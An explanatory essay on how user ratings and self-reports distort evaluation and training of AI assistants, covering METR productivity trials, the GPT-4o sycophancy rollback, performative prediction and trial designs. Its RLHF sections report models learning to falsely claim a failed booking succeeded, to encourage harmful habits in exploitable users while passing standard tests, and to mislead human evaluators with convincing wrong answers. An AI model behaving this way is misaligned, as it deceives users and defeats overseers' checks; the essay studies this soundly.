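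Becker and colleagues don't establish why the programmers misjudged AI's effect. The recordings show that when the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Time may seem to pass faster when work is easier, so the programmers may have mistaken a reduction in effort for a saving in time.

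### How far does the result go?

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that AI made the programmers 19% slower or added 24% to their total hours, depending on how one averages over tasks of very different lengths. The reanalysis gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.2% to +41.6% for the 19% figure, so the data don't quite rule out that AI made no difference. METR's own interval was about +2% to +39%.

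But the evidence that the programmers overestimated AI's help is much stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, while even the most favourable end of the wider interval is a cut of 0.2%.

People sometimes underestimate their gains instead. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes another coding experiment, with a narrow and well-defined task, in which participants estimated their gain at about 35%, but the measured gain was larger. A developer therefore can't correct users' claims by subtracting a standard amount for optimism, because claims about some kinds of task might need an upward correction.

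Optimistic self-reports seem to be more common across the research as a whole. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that perceived gains are more positive than objectively measured ones. Part of that difference may come from timing. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. The surveys could therefore show larger gains than the older experiments even if nobody exaggerated.

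### Programmers who would not work without AI

AI coding tools have improved greatly since METR's first trial, and the 19% slowdown does not describe the tools people use now. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure the change, but many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, a problem that was largely absent from the first trial.

In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit.

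The main reason is a selection effect. Some programmers who expected the most from AI refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

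Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take two hours each and the other five would take nine hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. METR believes that this kind of selection affected a minority of programmers and tasks, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example.

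Unfinished tasks could bias the estimate in the same direction. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If programmers mostly gave up on the slow tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Task times had also become harder to record, because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

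In Apple's study, drop-out made an older assistant look better than it was, while in METR's second trial the missing people and tasks made AI look worse. In both cases, people's opinions of the tool affected what evidence the researchers could collect about it.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models, unlike those of early 2025, speed programmers up materially. Later tests avoided asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and tried to make the same program run faster. With the newer model, Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large gain between models, but it doesn't show how either compares with no AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),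 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Bigger claims from better tools

People claimed larger benefits from the tools as the tools improved. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders, about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

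A user could honestly report that AI made them much faster but added little value. AI might let a researcher build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, even if the display hardly matters to the project. The researcher would never have spent a week on it without AI, so they have not saved a week.

METR also asked people to look back, and the median respondent thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was running that month, and its programmers took longer with AI while believing it made them faster. The two groups did different work, and the survey asked about value while the trial measured speed, so the trial doesn't prove the survey wrong. But it is a reason to be careful with people's memories of gains from older tools, especially now that they are used to better ones.

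The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with a strong opinion about AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less. The survey results don't show which of these explanations apply, because nobody measured what the staff would have produced without AI.

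METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine work that two of them had made public, and it is confident that both had overstated the gain.

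## What happens when a system is retrained on reports it has shaped?

A mistaken rating matters more once a developer trains on it, because it then influences the next version's answers. OpenAI suspects that training on such ratings contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer account on 2 May. According to the longer account, OpenAI scores a model's answers during training with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it, and the weight of each signal shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the new reward signal built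 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before release, the model generally did well in offline tests, which don't involve real users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. OpenAI now calls that decision wrong.

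OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, so the company was checking the model partly with the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that had become better at earning thumbs-ups would do well in such a test whether or not its advice had improved.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

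| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from users' ratings | OpenAI's knowledge of its own training |
| Trial users liked the new version | A/B test |
| The released model was noticeably more sycophantic | Usage and feedback after release |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | Inference ("we believe") |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | Inference ("likely") |
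| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the ratings, a comparison that would show what the ratings contributed. The short notice states without hedging that too much focus on short-term feedback was the cause, while the longer account describes its explanation as an early assessment.

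The two accounts also leave unclear how new the practice was. The notice says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, while the longer account presents the reward signal as an addition. Both could be true if the company had previously used ratings in some other way. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who took the longer account to mean that OpenAI had never before used the ratings as an additional reward. He thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

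### When a model changes its own training data

The GPT-4o update was a single pass through this feedback loop. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a mathematical theory of what happens over many rounds. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant will probably default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

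Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate once that model is in use. A developer who retrains repeatedly does this:

next θ = the settings that best fit D(current θ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. No other model would better fit the data that its use produces, so the developer sees no reason to change it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be the best one. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees heads 74% of the time, raises the forecast to 74%, sees 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads.

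The forecast with the smallest error, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and result, is 83% rather than 75%. The coin would then land heads only 77% of the time, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who searched for the most accurate model after deployment might therefore choose one that makes people more predictable, even if it doesn't make them better off.

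Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the standard conditions for guaranteeing that it will. The penalty for errors must be smooth and bowl-shaped, and a small change to the model must not change people's behaviour too much.

A newer result requires no limit on how people respond. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that with a suitable learning method, choosing at random among all the model versions so far becomes nearly stable after enough rounds. This makes stability easier to reach, but a stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model.

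### How an error carries over

The earlier model of star ratings can be extended to advice. Suppose a symptom checker scores how safe it is for people with certain symptoms to stay home. The developer later asks users how safe it turned out to be, and retrains the app to match the average answer. Let T be the correct score and D the app's current one:

average report = (1 − a)T + aD + b

Here a is the pull of the advice on reports, and b is a constant push towards pleasing answers, such as a habit of rating reassurance generously. The next version's score equals the average report. Subtracting T from both gives

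next error = a × current error + b

where the error is how far the app's score lies above the correct one. The table starts from an error of 1.

| Round | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | a = 0, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.2 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Without a push towards pleasing answers, the error halves each round and shrinks towards zero. The pull of the advice only delays a correction that would otherwise take one round. With b = 0.2, the error settles at 0.4, twice what it would be if reports were independent of the advice. In general, it settles at b/(1 − a) if a is below 1, so with a at 0.9 the lasting error would be ten times b.

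At that point the developer can't see the error, because the app's score and the average report are both 0.4 too high. If the app starts out exactly right, its true error grows from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 over the first three updates. But the error the developer measures, which is the gap between the app's scores and users' reports, halves with each update, from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025.

In the star-rating experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, a was between 0.17 and 0.35, which would enlarge a constant push by 20% to 54%. Those experiments concerned television and jokes, so health advice may not influence ratings as much. The GPT-4o incident is evidence about b, since OpenAI thinks that users' ratings favour agreeable answers. It isn't evidence about a, which measures how far ChatGPT's answers had already influenced those ratings.

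### Risk scores that change treatment

In medicine, the effect is often the opposite, because a high risk score prompts treatment that lowers the risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when researchers replace a risk score with one fitted to data from patients whose doctors were using the old score.

Suppose a score identifies a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. If researchers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug will look safer than it is. Similarly, if a flu vaccination campaign works, flu may look too rare to vaccinate against in the next year's data. These state effects bias the new score.

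Repeated updating can make the score swing up and down. In an invented example, a patient's risk without treatment is 60%, and each percentage point on the score leads to enough treatment to lower the risk by half a percentage point. The first score is 60%, which brings the risk down to 30%. The second score is therefore 30%, which leads to less treatment, so the risk rises to 45%. The scores eventually settle at 40%.

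The 40% score correctly predicts the risk for patients whose doctors treat them according to that score. But a doctor who read it as the risk without treatment, and decided that 40% was low enough to do nothing, would leave the patient with a 60% risk.

If each point on the score lowered the risk by a full point instead, the scores would never settle. Doctors would respond to a score of 60% with enough treatment to remove the risk, so the next score would be zero. They would then stop treating, and the risk would return to 60%. Liley and colleagues prove that a strong enough response to the score generally produces a permanent swing between two values, even if each new score fits its data perfectly. They also show that a better method of fitting scores can appear to perform worse after deployment, so a hospital might keep the older score.

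*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that this bias is inevitable when scores guide interventions in complex systems, and that heavier intervention makes it worse. The argument is mathematical, so it doesn't give the size of the bias at any particular hospital. Liley and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if doctors use a score only to tell patients about their prospects, not to choose a treatment.

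### From matching reports to maximising ratings

The symptom checker and the risk score are retrained to match what people report or what happens to them. Developers of AI assistants usually go further and train the model to produce the answers that score highest, so even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on people's preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a model agree with users more. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the main condition, training will have this effect if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user tend to score higher.

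The analysis assumes an idealised form of training, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour.

Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. By the usual formula for preference models, the agreeable answer scores about 0.2 points higher. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.1, retraining raises the odds that the model agrees from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so it agrees 88% of the time.

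Real training has limited data and doesn't optimise perfectly, so these figures are only illustrative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also reports experiments that confirm the direction of the effect. The preference model in the example predicts the raters' choices exactly, so a more accurate one wouldn't help.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Before the GPT-4o incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what repeated training on user ratings could do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the ratings, collected conversations with the new version, and repeated the process.

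In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting closely resembles the loop in the chest pain example. Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings of the assistant. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The advice changed what users did, their experience changed their ratings, and the ratings changed the next version's advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to have a good experience.

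In a third setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made only some users easy to exploit. These users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, and an average rating would not have revealed the problem either.

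The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. It shows that a model can learn through training to target such people if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them. The model targeted the simulated users even without an explicit description of them as gullible. Similar harmful behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model, but all these models are small and old by today's standards.

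### Wrong answers that sound right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 human evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. They gave ten computer science and engineering students ten minutes to judge a program written by a model. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They compared each model before and after RLHF, and for the question task they ran RLHF with two different preference models.

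| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 59% to 35%. After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few checks that the students wrote.

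The results for questions now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from what remained, so the model couldn't learn to be right. The preference models were never given the texts, so they could only reward arguments for sounding good.

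With a newer model, the full texts and some smaller changes, Chandna and colleagues found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the apparent gaming of the preference model disappeared. They tested only the general preference model and did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

They also go too far in attributing the gaming entirely to the missing text. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the texts again. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the gaming did not return. The original result was fragile, but the missing text alone doesn't explain it. The programming result has had less scrutiny, and the code also cut off about a third of those problems. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of that effect.

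*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique published on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that they deliberately withheld the text from the preference model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Their 2024 paper didn't mention this and described the training as standard practice, so the criticism is fair.

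The contested setup may be realistic for advice, however. A person with chest discomfort who rates an app's recommendation to rest hasn't seen a blood test, just as the preference model hadn't seen the text, so both can judge only whether the answer sounds convincing. The critique suggests that training on approval works much better when raters have the information they need, which users asking for advice often lack.

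### Evidence from live chatbots

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. They distinguish those ratings from ones by paid annotators, who supply most preference data. Carroll was also a lead author of the simulated-user experiments.

Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. A user, by contrast, has often just told the model about their fears, opinions and plans. But annotators can still share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

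*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on a live chatbot. The developers trained a model to predict which messages would receive a "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving that prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave more Love reactions to the versions trained with more weight on the prediction.

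The version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's social chatbots often gave a thumbs-up when saying good night, and a similar habit may explain the unnecessary endings. If Love reactions also cluster around goodbyes, a chatbot that says goodbye early will collect more of them.

This confirms with real users that training on ratings can raise the ratings while producing unwanted behaviour. The side effect was mild, though, and much less serious than encouraging addiction in vulnerable people. The training seems mainly to have changed the chatbot's personality. The test also can't show whether users were better off, because its main measure was the reaction the training aimed to increase.

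Preference models don't always share the bias in users' ratings. The one that Sharma and colleagues tested at Anthropic neither strongly favoured risky answers nor discouraged them.

### Why no intention is needed

All of this can happen without an assistant wanting good ratings or understanding how its developer will use them. A risk score is only a formula, yet retraining can make it swing between two values. With assistants, it is enough that replies vary and that training makes highly rated replies more common.

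In a version of the booking example with invented numbers, an assistant admits the error in 95 of 100 replies after a failed booking and falsely reports success in the other five. Users give a thumbs-up to 20% of the honest replies and 80% of the false ones. The developer trains the next version to imitate the replies that received a thumbs-up, 19 honest and four false. Even if the assistant never plans to deceive anyone, the share of false replies rises from 5% to 17%, then to 46%, 77% and 93% in the following rounds.

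The same process can explain why Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, made broken tool calls and asked evasive questions. Cursor treats each case as a bug report about its reward system, which is reasonable when engineers can spot the problem.

Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that one of their models wrote before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often justified deceiving the user for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this doesn't prove that the advice came from concern for the user. But a developer who looks only for stated harmful motives could miss most of the harmful behaviour.

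### Does it help to rely less on ratings?

In the symptom checker example, suppose user reports have a weight w in retraining, and the rest of the weight goes to an independent measure that is always right, such as hospital tests. The recursion becomes

next error = w × (a × current error + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 as before, the error settles at 0.4 if w is 1, at about 0.13 if w is 0.5, and at about 0.02 if w is 0.1. Halving the weight of the reports from 1 to 0.5 cuts the lasting error by two thirds, because it reduces both the constant amount added to the error and the fraction of each error that carries over.

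This result depends on the independent measure covering the same cases as the reports. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into their training data, up to 75% of the total, and the assistant still learned to encourage harmful habits. The safety examples came from other conversations, so the assistant could learn to behave well there and badly with exploitable users. Adding them also improved the assistant's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

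When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do this for many mathematical and programming tasks. For personal advice, they often have to use annotators, written principles or another AI model as the judge. Judgments made this way may depend less on what an individual user wants, but they still aren't based on how the advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues say human feedback is still central to training.

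Ratings can also affect a model without entering its training. If a developer trains ten versions without ratings and releases the one that earns the most thumbs-ups, users' ratings still determine how the assistant behaves. Choosing among ten versions influences the model much less than training on millions of ratings, but it can push in the same direction with every release. OpenAI relied partly on an A/B test of this kind when it decided to launch the April update, and has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

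## Which studies can detect the distortion?

In a randomised trial, the group that gets advice and the group that doesn't are alike on average at the start, but randomisation doesn't make their reports equally accurate. If researchers measure the outcome by asking people whether they recovered, advice can change the answers without affecting recovery.

Let p be the share of a group that truly recovers. The share that reports recovering is

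reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part counts people who recovered and say so. The second counts people who did not recover but say they did. Suppose half of each group recovers, so the advice has no effect. Without advice, reports have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. With advice, people are readier to report a success, so sensitivity rises to 0.95 and specificity falls to 0.75:

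without advice: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 50%

with advice: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 60%

The trial would show a benefit of 10 percentage points that doesn't exist. Recruiting more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Errors of the same size in both groups are less dangerous because they can hide part of a real effect but can't create one. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses an invented trial in which 80% of one group and 40% of the other respond to treatment. If sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 in both groups, the reported rates are 74% and 42%, so the measured effect is 32 points instead of 40.

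There is good reason to expect self-report errors to differ between treatment and control groups. *Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* explains that a diet programme can make people more aware of what they eat or more eager to appear compliant. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review of clinical trials that found larger effects on subjective outcomes where blinding was missing or imperfect. The simulations in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (Aaby and Siddique, 2021) examine how such errors bias the estimated effect and make real effects harder to detect.

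The direction of the error is harder to predict. *Differential reporting of fruit and vegetable intake among youth* (Sanjeevi, Lipsky et al., 2019) reports that most trials that checked diet reports against an objective measure found more misreporting in the group that received the programme. But one trial found no difference, and in another the programme made reports more accurate. A developer therefore has to measure the error in its own users.

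### Questions before and after advice

A study that asks people the same question before and after advice costs little to run, but it can't separate the effect of the advice from everything else that happens in between. People tend to open a health app when they feel worse than usual, so many would feel better a week later anyway. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives an example with a questionnaire that has an average score of 50. Real differences between people have a variance of 100 and measurement error has a variance of 64, so only 100/164 of a person's distance from the average should persist. Someone who scores 70 will score 62.2 on average the next time, without any treatment.

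The same article describes response shift, in which treatment changes the standard by which people judge their health. Someone who learns from an assistant what severe eczema looks like may rate their own as milder, even if it hasn't changed. A before-and-after comparison can also make good advice look useless, if the illness normally gets worse and the advice only slows the decline.

A fitness trial shows how much a control group can change a study's conclusion. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) randomly gave 54 people an exercise app with or without a language-model coach. Over four weeks, the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled with both versions. If the researchers had tested only the version with the coach, they might have credited the coach with the whole increase.

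Data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage for the coach, although its users reported more enjoyment and a stronger belief that their activity was good for them. Those feelings may have been real, and Jörke and colleagues suggest they could lead to more exercise later. The trial was too small and short to show whether they do.

Before-and-after figures can also mislead when different people answer the two questions. Cotte and colleagues report that among all users of the Portuguese symptom checker, the share who planned to manage at home rose from 13.7% before the assessment to 16.9% after it. Among the people they enrolled, the share hardly changed. The advice may have persuaded more of the wider group to manage at home, or people who planned to do so may have been more willing to answer the second question, which most of that group skipped.

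### Plans recorded before advice

If someone states a plan before receiving advice, the advice can't have influenced the plan. Researchers sometimes protect other baseline answers the same way. In *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, a trial of a therapy for people who hear voices, participants completed six days of reports before learning which group they were in.

But plans don't reliably predict what people will do. Fewer than half of the people in the Portuguese study did what they had planned. A control group makes plans much more useful because it shows how often people carry them out without advice.

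Suppose 100 people in each group plan to go to an emergency department, and 60 go in the control group and 45 in the advice group. Comparing the groups shows that the advice prevented 15 visits, whereas comparing plans with behaviour in the advice group alone would suggest 55. Researchers would also have to count people who had other plans but went to an emergency department, as many callers to the Australian helpline did.

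Asking people to record their plans may affect the result, because someone who has just typed "I'll see a doctor tomorrow" may feel more committed to going. *In randomization we trust?* makes the similar point that signing a consent form may strengthen people's commitment to change.

### The Solomon four-group design

The Solomon four-group design tests whether asking people questions beforehand affects the results. Researchers randomise people twice, once to advice or no advice and once to answer the questions beforehand or not. Everyone answers the questions at the end. Researchers can then calculate the difference between the advice and no-advice groups separately for people who answered beforehand and people who didn't.

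*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten such studies. In the most striking one, researchers trained Norwegian students to teach sex education to their peers. Six months later, they asked the students who had been sexually active before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

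| | Questionnaire beforehand | No questionnaire beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |
| Apparent effect of training | +19 points | −9 points |

An ordinary trial would have given everyone the first questionnaire and found a large benefit from the training. Without the questionnaire, the training appears useless or slightly harmful. However, one of the four groups had only 49 people, and the pattern was weaker and no longer significant after a year. In a study of cervical screening, by contrast, health education had a smaller effect among women interviewed beforehand (a gain of 6 points) than among the others (13 points). Across the ten studies, McCambridge and colleagues found only weak evidence that prior questions change the effect of an intervention on behaviour.

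The condom figures are also self-reports, so even a clear result would not show whether the questionnaire changed what the students did or what they said. Across many trials, questions alone have little effect on health behaviour. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) combined 43 studies in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Among trials that had registered their plans in advance, the estimate was −0.02, with an interval that included zero.

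Questions may affect later self-reports more than they affect behaviour. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* (Guo and Geng, 2026) used the Solomon design to test a 12-week app-based exercise programme. At the end, students who had also filled in the questionnaire at the start gave significantly different answers about their sporting ability and health habits from students who had not. For health habits, the first questionnaire accounted for nearly as much of the variation in final scores as the programme did (partial eta squared of 0.16 and 0.17).

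The questionnaire probably didn't change anyone's sporting ability, so those scores more likely reflect a change in how students reported it. Guo and Geng found no sign that the first questionnaire altered the effect of the programme, but with about 27 students in each group at the end, they could have detected only a very large difference.

Some researchers save money by leaving out a group. The protocol in *Online Personalized Normative Feedback to Foster Intention to Change and Help Seeking* (2026) has two control groups and one intervention group. This design can show whether prior questions affect the controls, but it can't directly test whether those questions change the effect of the intervention, since that requires two intervention groups.

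A further difficulty is that AI assistants ask questions as part of giving advice. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* warns about digital trials in which one group answers more questions than the other. If an assistant interviews its users for ten minutes and the control group gets a leaflet, the trial measures the combined effect of the interview and the advice. Giving both groups the interview would isolate the effect of the advice.

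### Randomising advice and the timing of questions

Researchers can test whether advice changes reports of symptoms by randomising both who gets advice and whether a question comes before or after the point where the advice would appear. The question might be "Did the pain spread to your arm yesterday?" Each person answers it only once, so nobody can repeat or correct an earlier answer.

| | Share saying yes, asked before that point | Share saying yes, asked after that point |
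|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 22% |
| Advice | 20% | 35% |

The two groups in the first column have had identical experiences when they answer, so any large gap between them would point to a fault in the randomisation. The rise of 2 points without advice comes from the extra minutes in the app. Advice raises the share by another 13 points:

(35 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 13

Advice can't change what happened yesterday, so the 13 points reflect a change in people's reports, not a state effect. Only an independent record of the symptom could show whether the reports became more or less accurate.

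The design works best for questions about the past, or about things that can't change in a few minutes. It also relies on people staying to answer. If some users close the app right after reading the advice, they never reach the later question, and this selection effect could produce the same 13 points. The sitcom experiment used part of this design by showing viewers a made-up rating before or after the show, but it varied when the rating appeared rather than when the question did.

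### Checking reports in both groups

The most direct way to find unequal errors is to compare self-reports with a reference outcome in both groups. Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues did this for the ASPIRE trial in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025). In ASPIRE, clinicians at American children's clinics were supposed to discuss safe gun storage with parents and offer them a free cable lock. Fifteen clinics got a reminder in their electronic records, and another 15 got the reminder plus training and support.

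Clinicians could record at each of 47,306 visits whether they had delivered the programme. The researchers also surveyed parents, 4,621 of whom said whether they had received it. If the parents' answers are correct, the accuracy of the clinicians' reports was as follows:

| | Reminder only | Reminder plus support |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58% | 84% |
| Specificity | 79% | 78% |

The extra support therefore came with a large change in how completely clinicians recorded what they had done. According to their reports alone, the support raised delivery by 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 30.3). After correction for the difference in accuracy, the estimate fell to 11.1 points (−1.3 to 23.5) and was no longer statistically significant.

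The simplest version of such a correction turns the misreporting formula around:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the recovery example, this gives (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 50% for the advice group, which is correct. The correction works only if researchers use each group's own sensitivity and specificity. If they average the two groups' values, the false benefit grows from 10 points to 13.3. A developer that checks reports in only one group, or uses accuracy figures from an earlier study, could therefore make the error worse by trying to correct it.

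The parents who answered the ASPIRE survey were not a random sample, and those who remembered the programme may have been more willing to reply. Isenberg and colleagues' method allows for this. It assumes that, among parents who match on whether they received the programme and on some details of the visit, answering the survey is unrelated to the clinician's record. That is plausible, since parents don't know what the clinician recorded.

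The same assumption is much weaker for a health assistant, because the person who gives the report also decides whether to attend the check. Someone who told the app they had recovered when they hadn't may want to avoid an examination. Researchers should therefore select people to check at random and try hard to get nearly all of them to attend.

Reference outcomes can be wrong too. The parents' answers in ASPIRE are self-reports, and callers to nurse lines often misremember what a professional told them. Health records also contain errors. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) simulates records with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76%, based on a real study. At those rates, if 14% of people have the outcome, the records will show it in 30%.

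A vaccination trial in Hong Kong checked self-reports against receipts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, randomised 374 people to a chatbot that tailored its messages and answered questions, or to one that sent standard videos. A year after the programme ended, 55 people in the first group and 35 in the second said they had been vaccinated. All 90 provided a receipt, so the extra vaccinations reported in the first group were real.

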